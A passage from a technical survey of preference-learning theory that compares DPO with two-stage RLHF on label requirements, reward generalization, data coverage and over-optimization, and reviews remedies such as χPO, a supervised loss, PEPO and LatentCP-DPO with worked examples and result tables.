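These measures can disagree widely. In the running example, A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1. Suppose the data compare only A with B, the reward estimates for those two are correct, and the model wrongly gives C a reward of 0. The error on the data is zero, but the resulting policy loses 0.35 in penalized value and falls 1.20 short of the best expected reward. Even π∗ falls 0.65 short of that reward, because the penalty keeps it from always answering C. Using a bound on the error on the data to bound the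 other errors requires an assumption about which responses the data cover.

### Dimension and near-certain preferences

Most of the theory assumes a linear reward, r(x,y) = ω·φ(x,y), with d known features φ and unknown weights ω. With n labeled comparisons, maximum likelihood estimates the reward differences in the data with an average squared error of about 4d/n, if n is large and preferences are weak. If the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3-8B's last layer were used as fixed features, 60,000 comparisons would give a typical error of about 0.5 in each reward difference, and halving that error would take four times as many comparisons.

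Estimating the reward gap takes more labels when the preference is strong, because the information each label gives about the gap is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that judges prefer the first response. The table shows how many labels one pair needs for each of two purposes.

| True gap | Preference probability | Labels for a standard error of 0.5 | Labels for a 95% chance that the majority is right |
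|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 16 | about 1,100 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 20 | 11 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 89 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 600 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 88,000 | 1 |

When nearly all judges prefer the same response, it is easy to tell which response ranks higher but hard to estimate the size of the reward gap. For large gaps, the precision of the estimate depends on the number of dissenting votes, and a standard error of 0.5 requires about four. At a gap of 10, only about one judge in 22,000 dissents, so reaching that precision takes about 88,000 comparisons.

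The size of a large gap can matter when judges have not compared two good responses directly. Suppose A beats C by 5 and B beats C by 6. Estimating the difference between A and B to within 0.5 takes about 2,200 labels on each of those pairs, whereas 20 would be enough if judges compared A with B directly. For ranking, the table's last column shows the effect of the gap. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) adds a second factor, how well the comparisons connect the responses, which it draws from the work of Pukdee and colleagues.

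Bounds for rewards in a range R therefore contain a factor that grows exponentially with R, with an exponent that depends on the proof. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses both e^R and e^(4R) in bounds on squared error, which at R = 5 are about 148 and 500 million. The table's numbers grow only like e^R, so the larger factor is probably very pessimistic. The paper also cites a conjecture that no method limited to a fixed set of binary labels can avoid exponential growth.

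### One stage or two

Whether DPO needs more labels than two-stage RLHF is still unsettled, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the question as part of an emerging theory. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*. They assume a linear reward with d_R features and values between 0 and 1, a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in d_P features before normalization, and perfect optimization. They measure the shortfall in true expected reward. Both methods have a bias from the KL penalty, and the remaining error is of order

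√(d_R/n) for two-stage RLHF, and d_P/(βn) for DPO.

If both dimensions equal d, DPO's rate is smaller than RLHF's once n exceeds d/β², which is 100,000 for d = 1,000 and β = 0.1. Nika and colleagues note that RLHF's rate is smaller when n is below d, which they consider the usual case for language models. But √(d/n) is then above 1, and no policy can lose more than 1 when all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so neither bound is informative unless the hidden constants are small.

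The different rates also don't show that the methods behave differently. Shi and colleagues point out that if the reward model and the policy use the same linear features of whole responses, they have the same parameters to estimate and need the same number of labels. The two rates then describe the same policy and differ in how the proofs convert reward error into lost value. A policy based on a wrong reward can lose value in proportion to the error, which gives √(d/n). But the penalized value is almost flat near π∗, so a small error lowers it by only about the squared error divided by 2β. For a typical error of 0.1, the loss is 0.005 at β = 1 and 0.05 at β = 0.1. Since the squared error is of order d/n, this gives d/(βn).

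The analysis gives a rule for choosing β in DPO. The bias grows in proportion to β, while the estimation error shrinks as 1/β, so the best β is of order √(d_P/n). With d_P = 1,000 features and n = 100,000 pairs, that is about 0.1, and four times as much data would halve it. At this β, DPO's error is also of order √(d_P/n), so it differs from RLHF's only in the dimension, and RLHF has an advantage if the reward takes fewer features to describe than the policy.

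### A sparse reward with a dense policy

In the half of their paper about finite data, Shi and colleagues construct a task where the reward is simpler than the policy even though both have d features per token. A response consists of two tokens, a and b, and its reward is

β[s·ψ(a) + q·ψ(a) + ψ₁(b)],

where ψ is a vector of d features and ψ₁ is its first entry. The vector s is sparse, with only k nonzero entries, while q is dense. The last two terms belong to the second token. They reach the reward model as a single feature of the pair (a, b), and the construction fixes that feature's weight at its true value. The reward model therefore only has to learn s.

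The policy's probability for the first token, a, has to reflect the term q·ψ(a). Once a is fixed, this term adds the same amount to the score of every possible b, so normalization removes it from the second token's probabilities. But the term still affects which first token is best, just as the rewards of the continuations of "Yes" affected its probability in the earlier example. The policy's target for the first token is therefore s + q. If s is (1, 0, 0, 0) and q is (0.3, −0.5, 0.4, 0.2), learning the reward model requires estimating one nonzero weight, while learning the policy requires estimating four.

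To exploit sparsity, the reward learner adds an ℓ1 penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes most of the weights to zero. Shi and colleagues take this learner's error rate from *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025). Its average squared error on the data is at most of order √(k log d / n), while DPO's is at least of order d/n.

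Ignoring constants, DPO's bound is larger only when n is below d²/(k log d), which is about 14,500 for d = 1,000 and k = 10.

| Comparisons | DPO, d/n | Sparse reward, √(k log d / n) | Sparse reward, k log d / n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.035 |
| 14,500 | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.005 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.026 | 0.0007 |

Beyond 14,500 comparisons, the theorem no longer separates the methods. The bound of √(k log d / n) is loose, though, so this doesn't mean that DPO overtakes the sparse learner. Yao and colleagues prove the faster rate in the last column under an extra condition on the features, and at that rate the sparse learner leads by a factor of about 14 at every n. The theorem about penalized value is weaker, giving RLHF a loss of order (k log d / n)^(1/4), which is below DPO's d/n only up to about 2,400 comparisons, again ignoring constants.

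The gain also depends on the sparse estimator's ℓ1 penalty. Without it, a lemma in the paper's appendix gives maximum likelihood an upper bound of order d/n for the reward model too. Ordinary reward models have no such penalty, so two-stage RLHF doesn't get this advantage automatically.

The comparison is also uneven because the lower bound applies to a learner that treats s + q as an unknown dense vector, as ordinary DPO does. The features and the reference model already determine q·ψ(a) up to a constant, so a DPO learner could compute this term in advance and penalize only departures from it. That would leave the same sparse problem that the reward model has. For long responses, computing the term would require averaging over every continuation, so it is still plausible that policies have a harder target. But this task is weak evidence of how large the effect is in real models. Razin, Lin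 and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, object that the result needs a nonstandard reward model and an estimator tailored to one particular true reward.

### The experiment with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs

Shi and colleagues also compared the two kinds of reward learning on GPT-2-large, using subsets of 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, labelled for either overall quality or safety. They trained one copy of the model with DPO and another as a separate reward model, replacing its output layer with one that gives a single reward score. All the models reached at least 85% accuracy on their training data. As the number of pairs fell, the separate reward model did better than DPO on both kinds of label.

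This result supports the claim that reward models need less data, but it doesn't test the proposed reason, since neither model used a sparse penalty. Shi and colleagues also say they did not tune the settings extensively. Both methods used the same learning rate, which may suit one better than the other, and the reward model trained on 9,000 safety pairs got six epochs instead of three.

### How implicit rewards generalize

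Other experiments hold the training data fixed and measure how well each kind of reward ranks new responses. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained Gemma and Mistral models on one preference dataset and tested them on data from the same source and from others. The explicit reward model was more accurate than the implicit one in 52% of the same-source comparisons and in over 90% of the rest, where it led by 3 percentage points on average and by 7 at most.

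The difference also appeared in training. Lin and colleagues ran two further rounds of DPO on Gemma-2B, labeling new responses with either the explicit or the implicit reward. The model's AlpacaEval score rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

Razin and colleagues compared the two rewards on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows average ranking accuracy.

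| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Reworded or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Another mathematics set | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

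They trace the gap to how each reward is computed. An explicit reward model applies one set of weights to the hidden representation of the whole response, so two responses with similar meanings tend to get similar scores. An implicit reward adds up the log-ratios of the specific tokens in the response. If every response is a single token and only the output layer is trainable, DPO changes only the scores of the chosen and rejected tokens. Two tokens that never appear in the data then keep equal implicit rewards, so accuracy on such pairs stays at 50% regardless of the number of labels.

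A controlled test showed the same weakness in longer responses. The models learned to prefer agreement over disagreement from four fixed wordings of each. The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked those wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit reward did so only 2% of the time. Training had apparently raised the implicit rewards of disagreeing paraphrases above those of agreeing ones.

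A model does not seem to need to learn to write good responses for its implicit reward to judge them well, so this is probably not why implicit rewards do worse. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles (routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start), which are much easier to check than to find. The implicit reward picked out the correct routes 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward, even though the model that supplied the implicit reward could not generate a single correct route.

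Shi and colleagues cite the results of Razin and colleagues to support their own theory about sparse rewards, but that theory doesn't explain why the implicit reward was ten points better on mathematics and code after training on chat. The token-level explanation also suggests a different remedy, which is to collect extra labels on more varied wordings. This might help a lot, whereas adding the same number of labels on the same wordings would help little.

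### What ratings add

Viano and colleagues supplement each binary label with a rating gap, the chosen response's numerical score minus the rejected one's. If the gap is measured with variance V, it provides information 1/V, regardless of the size of the true difference. With a standard deviation of 2, one rating gap provides as much information as about 1.3 labels when the true difference is 1, and about 38 labels when it is 5.

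Their ML-RDPO method assumes that the measurement errors are Gaussian and independent of the labels. Its loss on a pair is

−log σ(m) + (g − m)²/(2V),

where m is the margin. The first term is the DPO loss and the second is the reward distillation loss of Fisch and colleagues. The number of pairs needed grows with the smaller of e^R·R² and R² + V, so accurate ratings remove the exponential factor. At R = 5 and V = 4, these are about 3,700 and 29. A pair without a rating can simply omit the second term.

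A second method, RDPO, subtracts (β/β₁)g from the margin inside the DPO loss, so a smaller β₁ gives the ratings more weight. In theory, RDPO is at least as good as DPO up to constants, but only if the developer sets β₁ according to the ratings' accuracy, which is usually unknown. When Viano and colleagues swapped the scores in 10% or 30% of pairs, performance fell quickly with β₁ = 1/40 but hardly changed with β₁ = 1/10.

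Zephyr-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B were trained on UltraFeedback and each tested on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. RDPO came first in three of the six tests and second or third in the others. With Mistral-7B, ML-RDPO beat DPO even when half the pairs had no rating.

It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the extra information. RDPO's ideal policy is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β + r̂/β₁), where r is the true reward and r̂ is the rating. If the ratings are perfect and β₁ = β, this is the same as DPO's ideal policy with β halved. The main experiments used 0.1 for both, so a fair baseline would include DPO at a lower β. In the UltraFeedback pairs, the chosen response is the one with the higher score, so the label adds no information beyond the ratings and the independence assumption fails. The experiments also did not vary the number of pairs, so they don't test the predicted rate.

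### Dataset size in current models

Few published experiments vary the number of pairs and keep everything else fixed. The curves from Shi and colleagues stop at 9,000 pairs, on a model from 2019. OpenAI's summarization study went up to 64,000 comparisons, but only for reward models. There seems to be no comparable curve for DPO on a current large model. Recent recipes use from about 18,000 pairs (Limite 1B, counting repeats) to 245,898 (Apertus), but they differ in too many other ways to show the effect of dataset size.

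The theory can't fill the gap, because nobody knows which d to use. If d counts all 8 billion parameters of a model, d/n is above 30,000 for the Apertus dataset, which is too large to give a useful bound. Yao and colleagues show that their lower bound depends on the number of independent directions in which the paired responses differ. This number is never more than the number of pairs and may be far smaller, but it is hard to define for a network whose features change during training. A developer can still estimate the value of more labels by training on a quarter, a half and all of the data. The analysis by Nika and colleagues suggests retuning β at each size, since the best value should fall as the dataset grows.

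## Data coverage and over-optimization

Many of the bounds in the last section limit the error on pairs like those in the data. After training, however, the policy generates its own responses, and the labels become less informative about its quality as those responses differ more from the ones judges compared. This is the usual explanation for over-optimization, in which true quality falls while the training objective keeps improving.

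### Quality rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in two-stage RLHF. A fixed "gold-standard" reward model stood in for human judges and labelled the data used to train a second reward model, the proxy. They then optimized against the proxy and used the gold score to measure how over-optimization harms true quality, which avoided paying for human labels at every step.

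DPO can also over-optimize, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model grew. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from the reference, and its win rate declined almost at once. IPO stayed closer to the reference at the same β, and with the largest model it showed little or no decline.

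When β was small, the win rate peaked after about a quarter of the first pass over the data. The model had not seen any pair twice when the decline began, so memorizing repeated examples can't explain it.

They also fitted the formula that Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, it predicts a quality of d(a − b log d), where a and b are fitted constants. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. However, a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the data don't favor Gao and colleagues' formula over that one.

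A developer can't easily detect the decline from the training statistics. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward had a discernible relationship with the win rate. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with larger models. DPO's win rate rose for a few epochs and then dropped, and the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was not the best.

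Length explains only part of the decline. Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty, and the win rate still rose and then fell. When they regressed the log-ratio of each sampled response on its length, length explained more of the variation in the smallest model and in models held close to the reference. This suggests that a model with limited capacity learns the simplest feature of the labels first.

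### The coverage coefficient

The theory of over-optimization needs a measure of how far a policy has moved from the data. The coverage coefficient of a policy π is

Cov(π) = E_π[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = sum over y of π(y|x)² / π_ref(y|x),

averaged over prompts. This version assumes that the reference model wrote the responses in the dataset. If something else wrote them, its distribution π_data belongs in the denominator. Papers on reinforcement learning call the quantity a concentrability coefficient.

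In the running example, the reference model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Policy | Calculation | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 | 1 |
| DPO's ideal policy, β = 1 | 0.18²/0.5 + 0.29²/0.3 + 0.53²/0.2 | 1.75 |
| Always A | 1/0.5 | 2 |
| Always B | 1/0.3 | 3.3 |
| Always C | 1/0.2 | 5 |

Cov(π) is at least 1, and a larger value means worse coverage. Roughly, n responses from the reference model are as useful as n/Cov(π) responses from π itself.

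The coefficient limits how much an error in the learned reward can grow when the policy changes. If the root-mean-square error is ε on responses from the reference model, then the average error on responses from π is at most ε√Cov(π), by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Suppose the learned reward is right for A and B but 0.5 too high for C. Its root-mean-square error under the reference model is √(0.2 × 0.25) = 0.22. A policy that always answers C has an error of 0.5, which is exactly √5 times as large.

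With three responses the coefficient can't exceed 5, but with real text it can be far larger. If the reference model is evenly split between two tokens and the policy changes the split to 61–39, the coefficient for that token is about 1.05. The coefficients of successive tokens multiply, so 100 such changes give a coefficient above 100, and 500 give one above 10 billion.

### One good policy or every policy

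Guarantees for preference training come in two kinds. Under the weaker kind, the data must cover even the worst-covered policy in the class, so the number of labels needed grows with the largest value of Cov(π). The stronger kind compares the trained policy with any chosen policy π†, and the number of labels needed grows only with Cov(π†).

Suppose the reference model gives one good response half the time and another response once in a million samples. To perform nearly as well as the policy that always gives the good response, an algorithm with the stronger guarantee needs a number of samples proportional to 2, while one with the weaker guarantee needs a number proportional to a million. The weaker guarantee requires more data because the reward estimate for the rare response might be far too high, and the policy would then shift toward that response.

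*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO and IPO need a stricter condition on the data than two-stage RLHF does. This condition, global coverage, limits the largest value of the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), rather than its average, for every policy. The paper shows that without it DPO can't guarantee good performance, even with bounded rewards. Two-stage RLHF needs only a local condition, which limits the ratio for policies within some KL divergence of the reference model. RLHF can stay in that region because it measures the KL divergence on its own samples, whereas DPO never samples from the policy.

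Song and colleagues also prove that a DPO policy can have an infinite KL divergence from the reference model. Their proof, like the earlier argument for PPO, requires a response with zero probability under the reference model. If that probability is small but nonzero, the divergence is finite but can still be large.

Their remedy, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), adds a KL penalty computed on unlabelled samples from the current policy to the DPO loss. On Reddit summaries, HyPO scored higher than DPO in GPT-4 evaluations and stayed closer to the reference model. It also outperformed DPO on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback.

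The local condition still allows large changes in the probability of individual responses. Song and colleagues point out that a policy with KL divergence K can make a response exp(K/π(y|x)) times as likely as it was. If the reference model gives a response once in 220,000 attempts and the new policy gives it once in ten, the ratio is 22,000, yet the KL divergence is only 0.9. The coverage coefficient is 2,200, so an error in the learned reward could grow 47-fold while the KL penalty stayed small.

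### Why the KL penalty is weak

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the weakness of the KL penalty causes over-optimization in both DPO and RLHF. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy under this penalty can make a rare response with the highest reward up to e^10 (about 22,000) times as likely as it is under the reference policy.

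They propose adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty, with the same weight β on both. The chi-squared divergence, in their scaling, is

D_χ²(π || π_ref) = ½ E_ref[(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) − 1)²] = ½(Cov(π) − 1),

where E_ref is an average over responses from the reference model. The penalty therefore charges the policy directly for poor coverage. Under the mixed penalty, no response can become more than 1 + 1/β = 11 times as likely in this example, and the exact limit is 8.8.

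The table shows how the two penalties affect a response that wrongly has a learned reward of 1 when every other response has a learned reward of 0, again with β = 0.1.

| Probability under the reference | With the KL penalty | With the mixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.72 |
| 0.001 | 0.96 | 0.009 |
| 0.00001 | 0.18 | 0.00009 |

The first response appears in a tenth of the reward model's data, so a high estimate for it is probably right. The model has hardly any data on the third. The mixed penalty lets the policy follow the estimate for the first response but makes it almost ignore the estimate for the third. Theorists call this principle pessimism, which means treating a response as worse than its estimate suggests when there is little data about it.

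### Deriving χPO

Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) builds the mixed penalty into a DPO-style loss. The mixed penalty is an f-divergence with

f(t) = ½(t − 1)² + t log t,

where t is the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Its derivative is t + log t, so the substitution described under other penalties expresses the reward as β(t + log t) plus a term that cancels within a pair. Writing φ(t) = t + log t, and t_w and t_l for the ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, the loss is

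−log σ(clip[βφ(t_w) − βφ(t_l)]).

The chi-squared part alone would give φ(t) = t, which fails the condition for a valid substitution because it stays finite as t falls to zero. The logarithm fixes this, and Huang and colleagues show that their guarantee holds for any φ(t) = t + c log t with 0 < c ≤ 1.

The clip keeps the margin between −2R and 2R, where R is the range of the true rewards. It is necessary in practice because the term t, which is the ratio, can easily become very large for a long response. At β = 0.1, a log-ratio of 5 gives t = 148 and an implicit reward of 15, even if true rewards never exceed 1.

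The new term affects increases in a response's probability much more than decreases. To create a reward gap of 1 at β = 0.1 by raising only the chosen response's probability, DPO must multiply it by 22,000 and χPO by 8.8. To create the same gap by lowering only the rejected response's probability, DPO must divide it by 22,000 and χPO by about 8,100. χPO can therefore still suppress responses almost as strongly as DPO, but the freed probability can't concentrate on a response that the reference model hardly ever gives.

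### The guarantee and the role of β

The main theorem compares the true expected reward of χPO's policy with that of any comparator π†, without subtracting a penalty. Let ε² be the squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's responses, which is of order

ε² = V²e^(4R) log|Π| / n.

Here n is the number of comparisons, |Π| is the number of policies in the class (the theory extends to infinite classes), and V bounds the differences in implicit reward. With high probability and up to constants, the shortfall is at most

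ε√Cov(π†) + β Cov(π†) + ε²/β.

The second term is the bias from the penalty, which counts against any policy that differs from the reference model, even a good one. The third is the over-optimization error. Suppose ε = 0.01 and Cov(π†) = 2. At β = 0.007, each of the three terms is about 0.014, and the total is about 0.04. At β = 0.1 the bias alone is 0.2, and at β = 0.001 the over-optimization error alone is 0.1.

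The proof's main achievement is that the third term doesn't contain the coverage of the trained policy. The learned reward can overestimate the value of the trained policy π by at most about ε√Cov(π), while the penalty subtracts about β Cov(π). With x = √Cov(π), the difference εx − βx² is at most ε²/(4β), however far the policy moves. A KL penalty can't cancel the error like this, because it can stay small while the coverage coefficient grows into the thousands.

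The best β depends on Cov(π†), which nobody knows in advance. A single β proportional to ε works for every comparator, but the shortfall then grows linearly with Cov(π†) rather than with its square root.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with four responses and n comparisons. The reference model gives a safe response, whose true reward is 0.5, with probability 1/2. Two rare responses each have probability 1/(2n), and one has a reward of 1 and the other 0. A fourth response, with a reward of 0, has the remaining probability. The only two candidate reward functions differ in which rare response has the reward of 1.

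For large n, the data contain neither rare response about 13% of the time. The two reward functions then fit equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one. For n = 1,000, the table gives the true expected reward when the learner picks the wrong one. The reference model scores 0.25, and always giving the safe response scores 0.50.

| β | KL penalty | Mixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
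| 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.49 |

At large β, the mixed penalty does slightly worse because it is more conservative, but it lets a developer lower β safely. With the KL penalty, the policy at β = 0.05 gives the bad rare response 96% of the time. Every response in the dataset has become less likely at that β, so this is another way likelihood displacement can occur. Two-stage RLHF with the same reward function would produce the same policy.

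In an extended version of the example with two prompts, the KL-penalized policy's shortfall shrinks no faster than 1/log n for any choice of β, whereas χPO's shrinks like 1/√n. Huang and colleagues call the first rate exponentially slower, but this describes the long run, and the constant in the lower bound is small. With a million comparisons and large β, the proven minimum shortfall is only 0.003.

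### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires Bradley-Terry preferences and a policy class that contains the optimal policy under the mixed penalty. It also assumes that both responses in every pair are independent draws from the reference model, that the implicit rewards are bounded, and that training finds the exact minimum. The bound contains the exponential factor e^(4R) from the last section, so developers can't use it to decide how many labels to collect.

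A two-stage version with a smoothed chi-squared penalty avoids the dependence on V, but the Bradley-Terry assumption is harder to drop. For general preferences, where the goal is a policy that no other policy beats, Huang and colleagues prove that covering one good policy isn't enough for any algorithm. They construct two problems in which the data cover a solution well, with no ratio above 2, yet every algorithm has a constant error on one of them, regardless of the number of labels. This is plausible because checking that nothing beats a policy requires data about the policies that might beat it. They also give an iterative version of χPO for this setting, with a guarantee under a stronger coverage condition.

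### χPO on summarization

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on the Reddit summaries, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and three runs per setting. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won against a baseline, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
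| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

At the usual setting of β = 0.05 and one epoch, χPO and DPO are indistinguishable. χPO does better when training runs longer or β is too small, conditions under which DPO's win rate collapses. χPO can still over-optimize, and its win rate also fell by eight points between the second and fourth epochs at β = 0.05.

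χPO stayed much closer to the reference model at the same β, so part of its advantage is simply a stronger penalty. Its best result is less than one point above DPO's best. The case for χPO is therefore that it forgives poor settings, which is useful given how poorly the validation loss predicts quality. The evidence comes from one small model and one task. The dataset's summaries were also not written by Pythia, so the experiment didn't meet the theorem's own assumption about the data.

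### Adding a supervised loss

A simpler form of pessimism adds a supervised term to DPO:

DPO loss − κβ E_ref[log π(y|x)],

where κ is a weight. This rewards the policy for keeping the reference model's responses likely. Up to a constant, the extra term is κβ times the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref || π), which is the penalty that Fisch and colleagues added to reward distillation.

The term comes from a worst-case problem. The ideal pessimist would choose the policy that does best under the least favourable reward function, where a reward function must pay for fitting the labels badly:

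max over π, min over r of κ(E_π[r] − E_ref[r] − β KL(π || π_ref)) + L(r),

with L(r) as the logistic loss. This is hard to solve for a language model. If one swaps the order and picks the reward function first, the best policy for each r is the familiar KL-penalized optimum. Its value in the bracket is exactly β KL(π_ref || π), which gives the simple loss above.

The dispute is about swapping the maximum and minimum. According to Huang and colleagues, *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) proves that, for general classes of reward functions, the original worst-case problem needs coverage of only one good policy. The minimax theorem allows the swap if the class is convex, meaning that the average of any two members is also a member. Linear rewards satisfy this condition, but neural networks don't, because averaging the outputs of two networks generally gives a function that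 no network of the same size can represent.

Huang and colleagues use the extended version of their example to show that the loss can fail without convexity. When neither rare response appears in the data, the two candidate reward functions have the same DPO loss and, by symmetry, the same supervised loss, so the extra term doesn't help choose between them, whatever its weight.

If the class also contained the average of the two reward functions, which gives both rare responses a reward of 0.5, the supervised term in the four-response example would favour this average, and the resulting policy would give the safe response almost every time. The counterexample proves that no guarantee holds for all classes, but it depends on a class with only two members. A network with billions of parameters can represent many intermediate reward functions, so the failure may be much milder in practice. Nobody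 seems to have measured how far a real policy class departs from convexity.

In practice, the supervised term had a mixed record in the experiments on likelihood displacement described earlier.

### PEPO, an ensemble on separate data

χPO and the supervised loss both use a known distribution to decide which responses the data cover. Barla and colleagues use disagreement between models instead. Their method, Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization (PEPO), splits the dataset into L equal parts and trains a separate policy on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. The combined policy is

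π_out(y|x) proportional to the smallest value of π_ℓ(y|x)e^(−ζ_ℓ(x)) among the L policies,

where ζ_ℓ(x) is a correction for each prompt that puts the policies' implicit rewards on a common scale.

Suppose, ignoring the correction, that one policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05. Taking the smaller probability for each response gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, which rescale to 0.77, 0.15 and 0.08. Response C loses most of its probability because only one policy gives it a high probability. If the policies' errors are independent, a response with high probability under all of them is unlikely to have it because of chance errors in a few labels.

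The guarantee covers the tabular case, in which every prompt and response has its own parameter. The shortfall in penalized value against any comparator is of order

√(Cov(π†) e^R |X| |Y|² / n),

leaving out logarithms and polynomial factors in R. |X| and |Y| are the numbers of possible prompts and responses, and Cov(π†) uses the true data distribution. A second bound, which shrinks like 1/(βn), is better when β is large. The developer doesn't need to know Cov(π†) to get the square root, as one does with χPO.

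This theory is hard to apply to language models. For one prompt and three responses, it requires 19 policies at 95% confidence, while the experiments used two to four. For responses of 100 tokens, it would require about 7,600 policies, and |Y|² would be so large that the bound would be meaningless.

The proof also seems to have a gap, because it assumes that each policy can match the observed choice frequency on every pair after a small adjustment. With three or more responses, finite samples almost never satisfy the triangle condition, so no policy can match all the frequencies at once. The result may be repairable, since the errors shrink with more data, but the published argument is complete only when each prompt has two responses.

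**Sampling time.** Nobody can compute the normalizing sum for whole responses, so Barla and colleagues use rejection sampling. One policy proposes a response, and the sampler accepts it with a probability equal to the smallest probability any of the policies gives that response, divided by the proposing policy's own. In the example above, it would accept 65% of proposals. With language models, the acceptance rate fell towards zero as training went on. Answering and scoring the 805 AlpacaEval 2 prompts took about 80 hours on an A100 GPU, even with a limit of about 16 attempts per answer.

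A faster version takes the smallest probability that any policy assigns to each token and normalizes over the vocabulary, which cut the time to 1.25 hours. This rule is more pessimistic because a response loses probability if even one policy assigns a low probability to one of its tokens.

Barla and colleagues trained models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. They measured how often each trained model's answers beat those of its starting point on AlpacaEval 2, with Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the judge.

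| Model | PEPO (token level) | χPO | DPO + supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1 ± 1.5 | 70.7 ± 1.6 | 69.7 ± 1.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2 ± 1.2 | 82.8 ± 1.3 | 72.4 ± 1.6 |

These results are from each method's best epoch, chosen using the test itself. DPO's win rate rose and then fell, while PEPO's rose and levelled off once L was large enough (three for Llama, two for the 7-billion-parameter models). With Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B, a larger L lowered the win rate because each policy had less data. The paper also reports good results with Yi-34B.

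The comparison supports PEPO, but each run used only one random seed. It also doesn't separate the effect of pessimism from the general benefit of combining several models, since even plain averaging often helps. The policies are small adapters on the same frozen network, which saves memory, but they may share errors about responses missing from all their training data.

PEPO produces a rule for combining several models rather than a single checkpoint that can be trained further. Barla and colleagues therefore recommend it only as the last step of post-training, which rules it out for recipes like Olmo 3's that follow preference optimization with reinforcement learning.

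### LatentCP-DPO and bias that remains

*LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's predictions into sets that contain the true answer at a guaranteed rate.

The developer first trains an ordinary DPO policy, the pilot, on part of the labelled data. The developer then scores each label in a separate part by minus the log of the probability the pilot gives it, and finds a threshold that a share 1 − γ of the scores fall below. Suppose γ = 0.1 and the threshold is 1.5. If the pilot gives the first response a 95% chance of winning, the two possible labels score 0.05 and 3.0, so only the first falls below the threshold. At 60%, the scores are 0.51 and 0.92, so both labels remain possible.

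The second step turns these sets into ranges for the reward difference. If only one label remains, the range contains every difference that gives that label a probability of at least 1 − γ/α, where α is a chosen error rate larger than γ. If both labels remain, the range contains all differences. Under Bradley-Terry and suitable sampling, the range contains the true difference with probability at least 1 − α.

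In the last step, the developer trains a new policy on pairs without labels, using the worst preference probability in each range. When one label remains, the loss on a pair with margin m in its favour is

−log σ(m) + (γ/α) max(m, 0).

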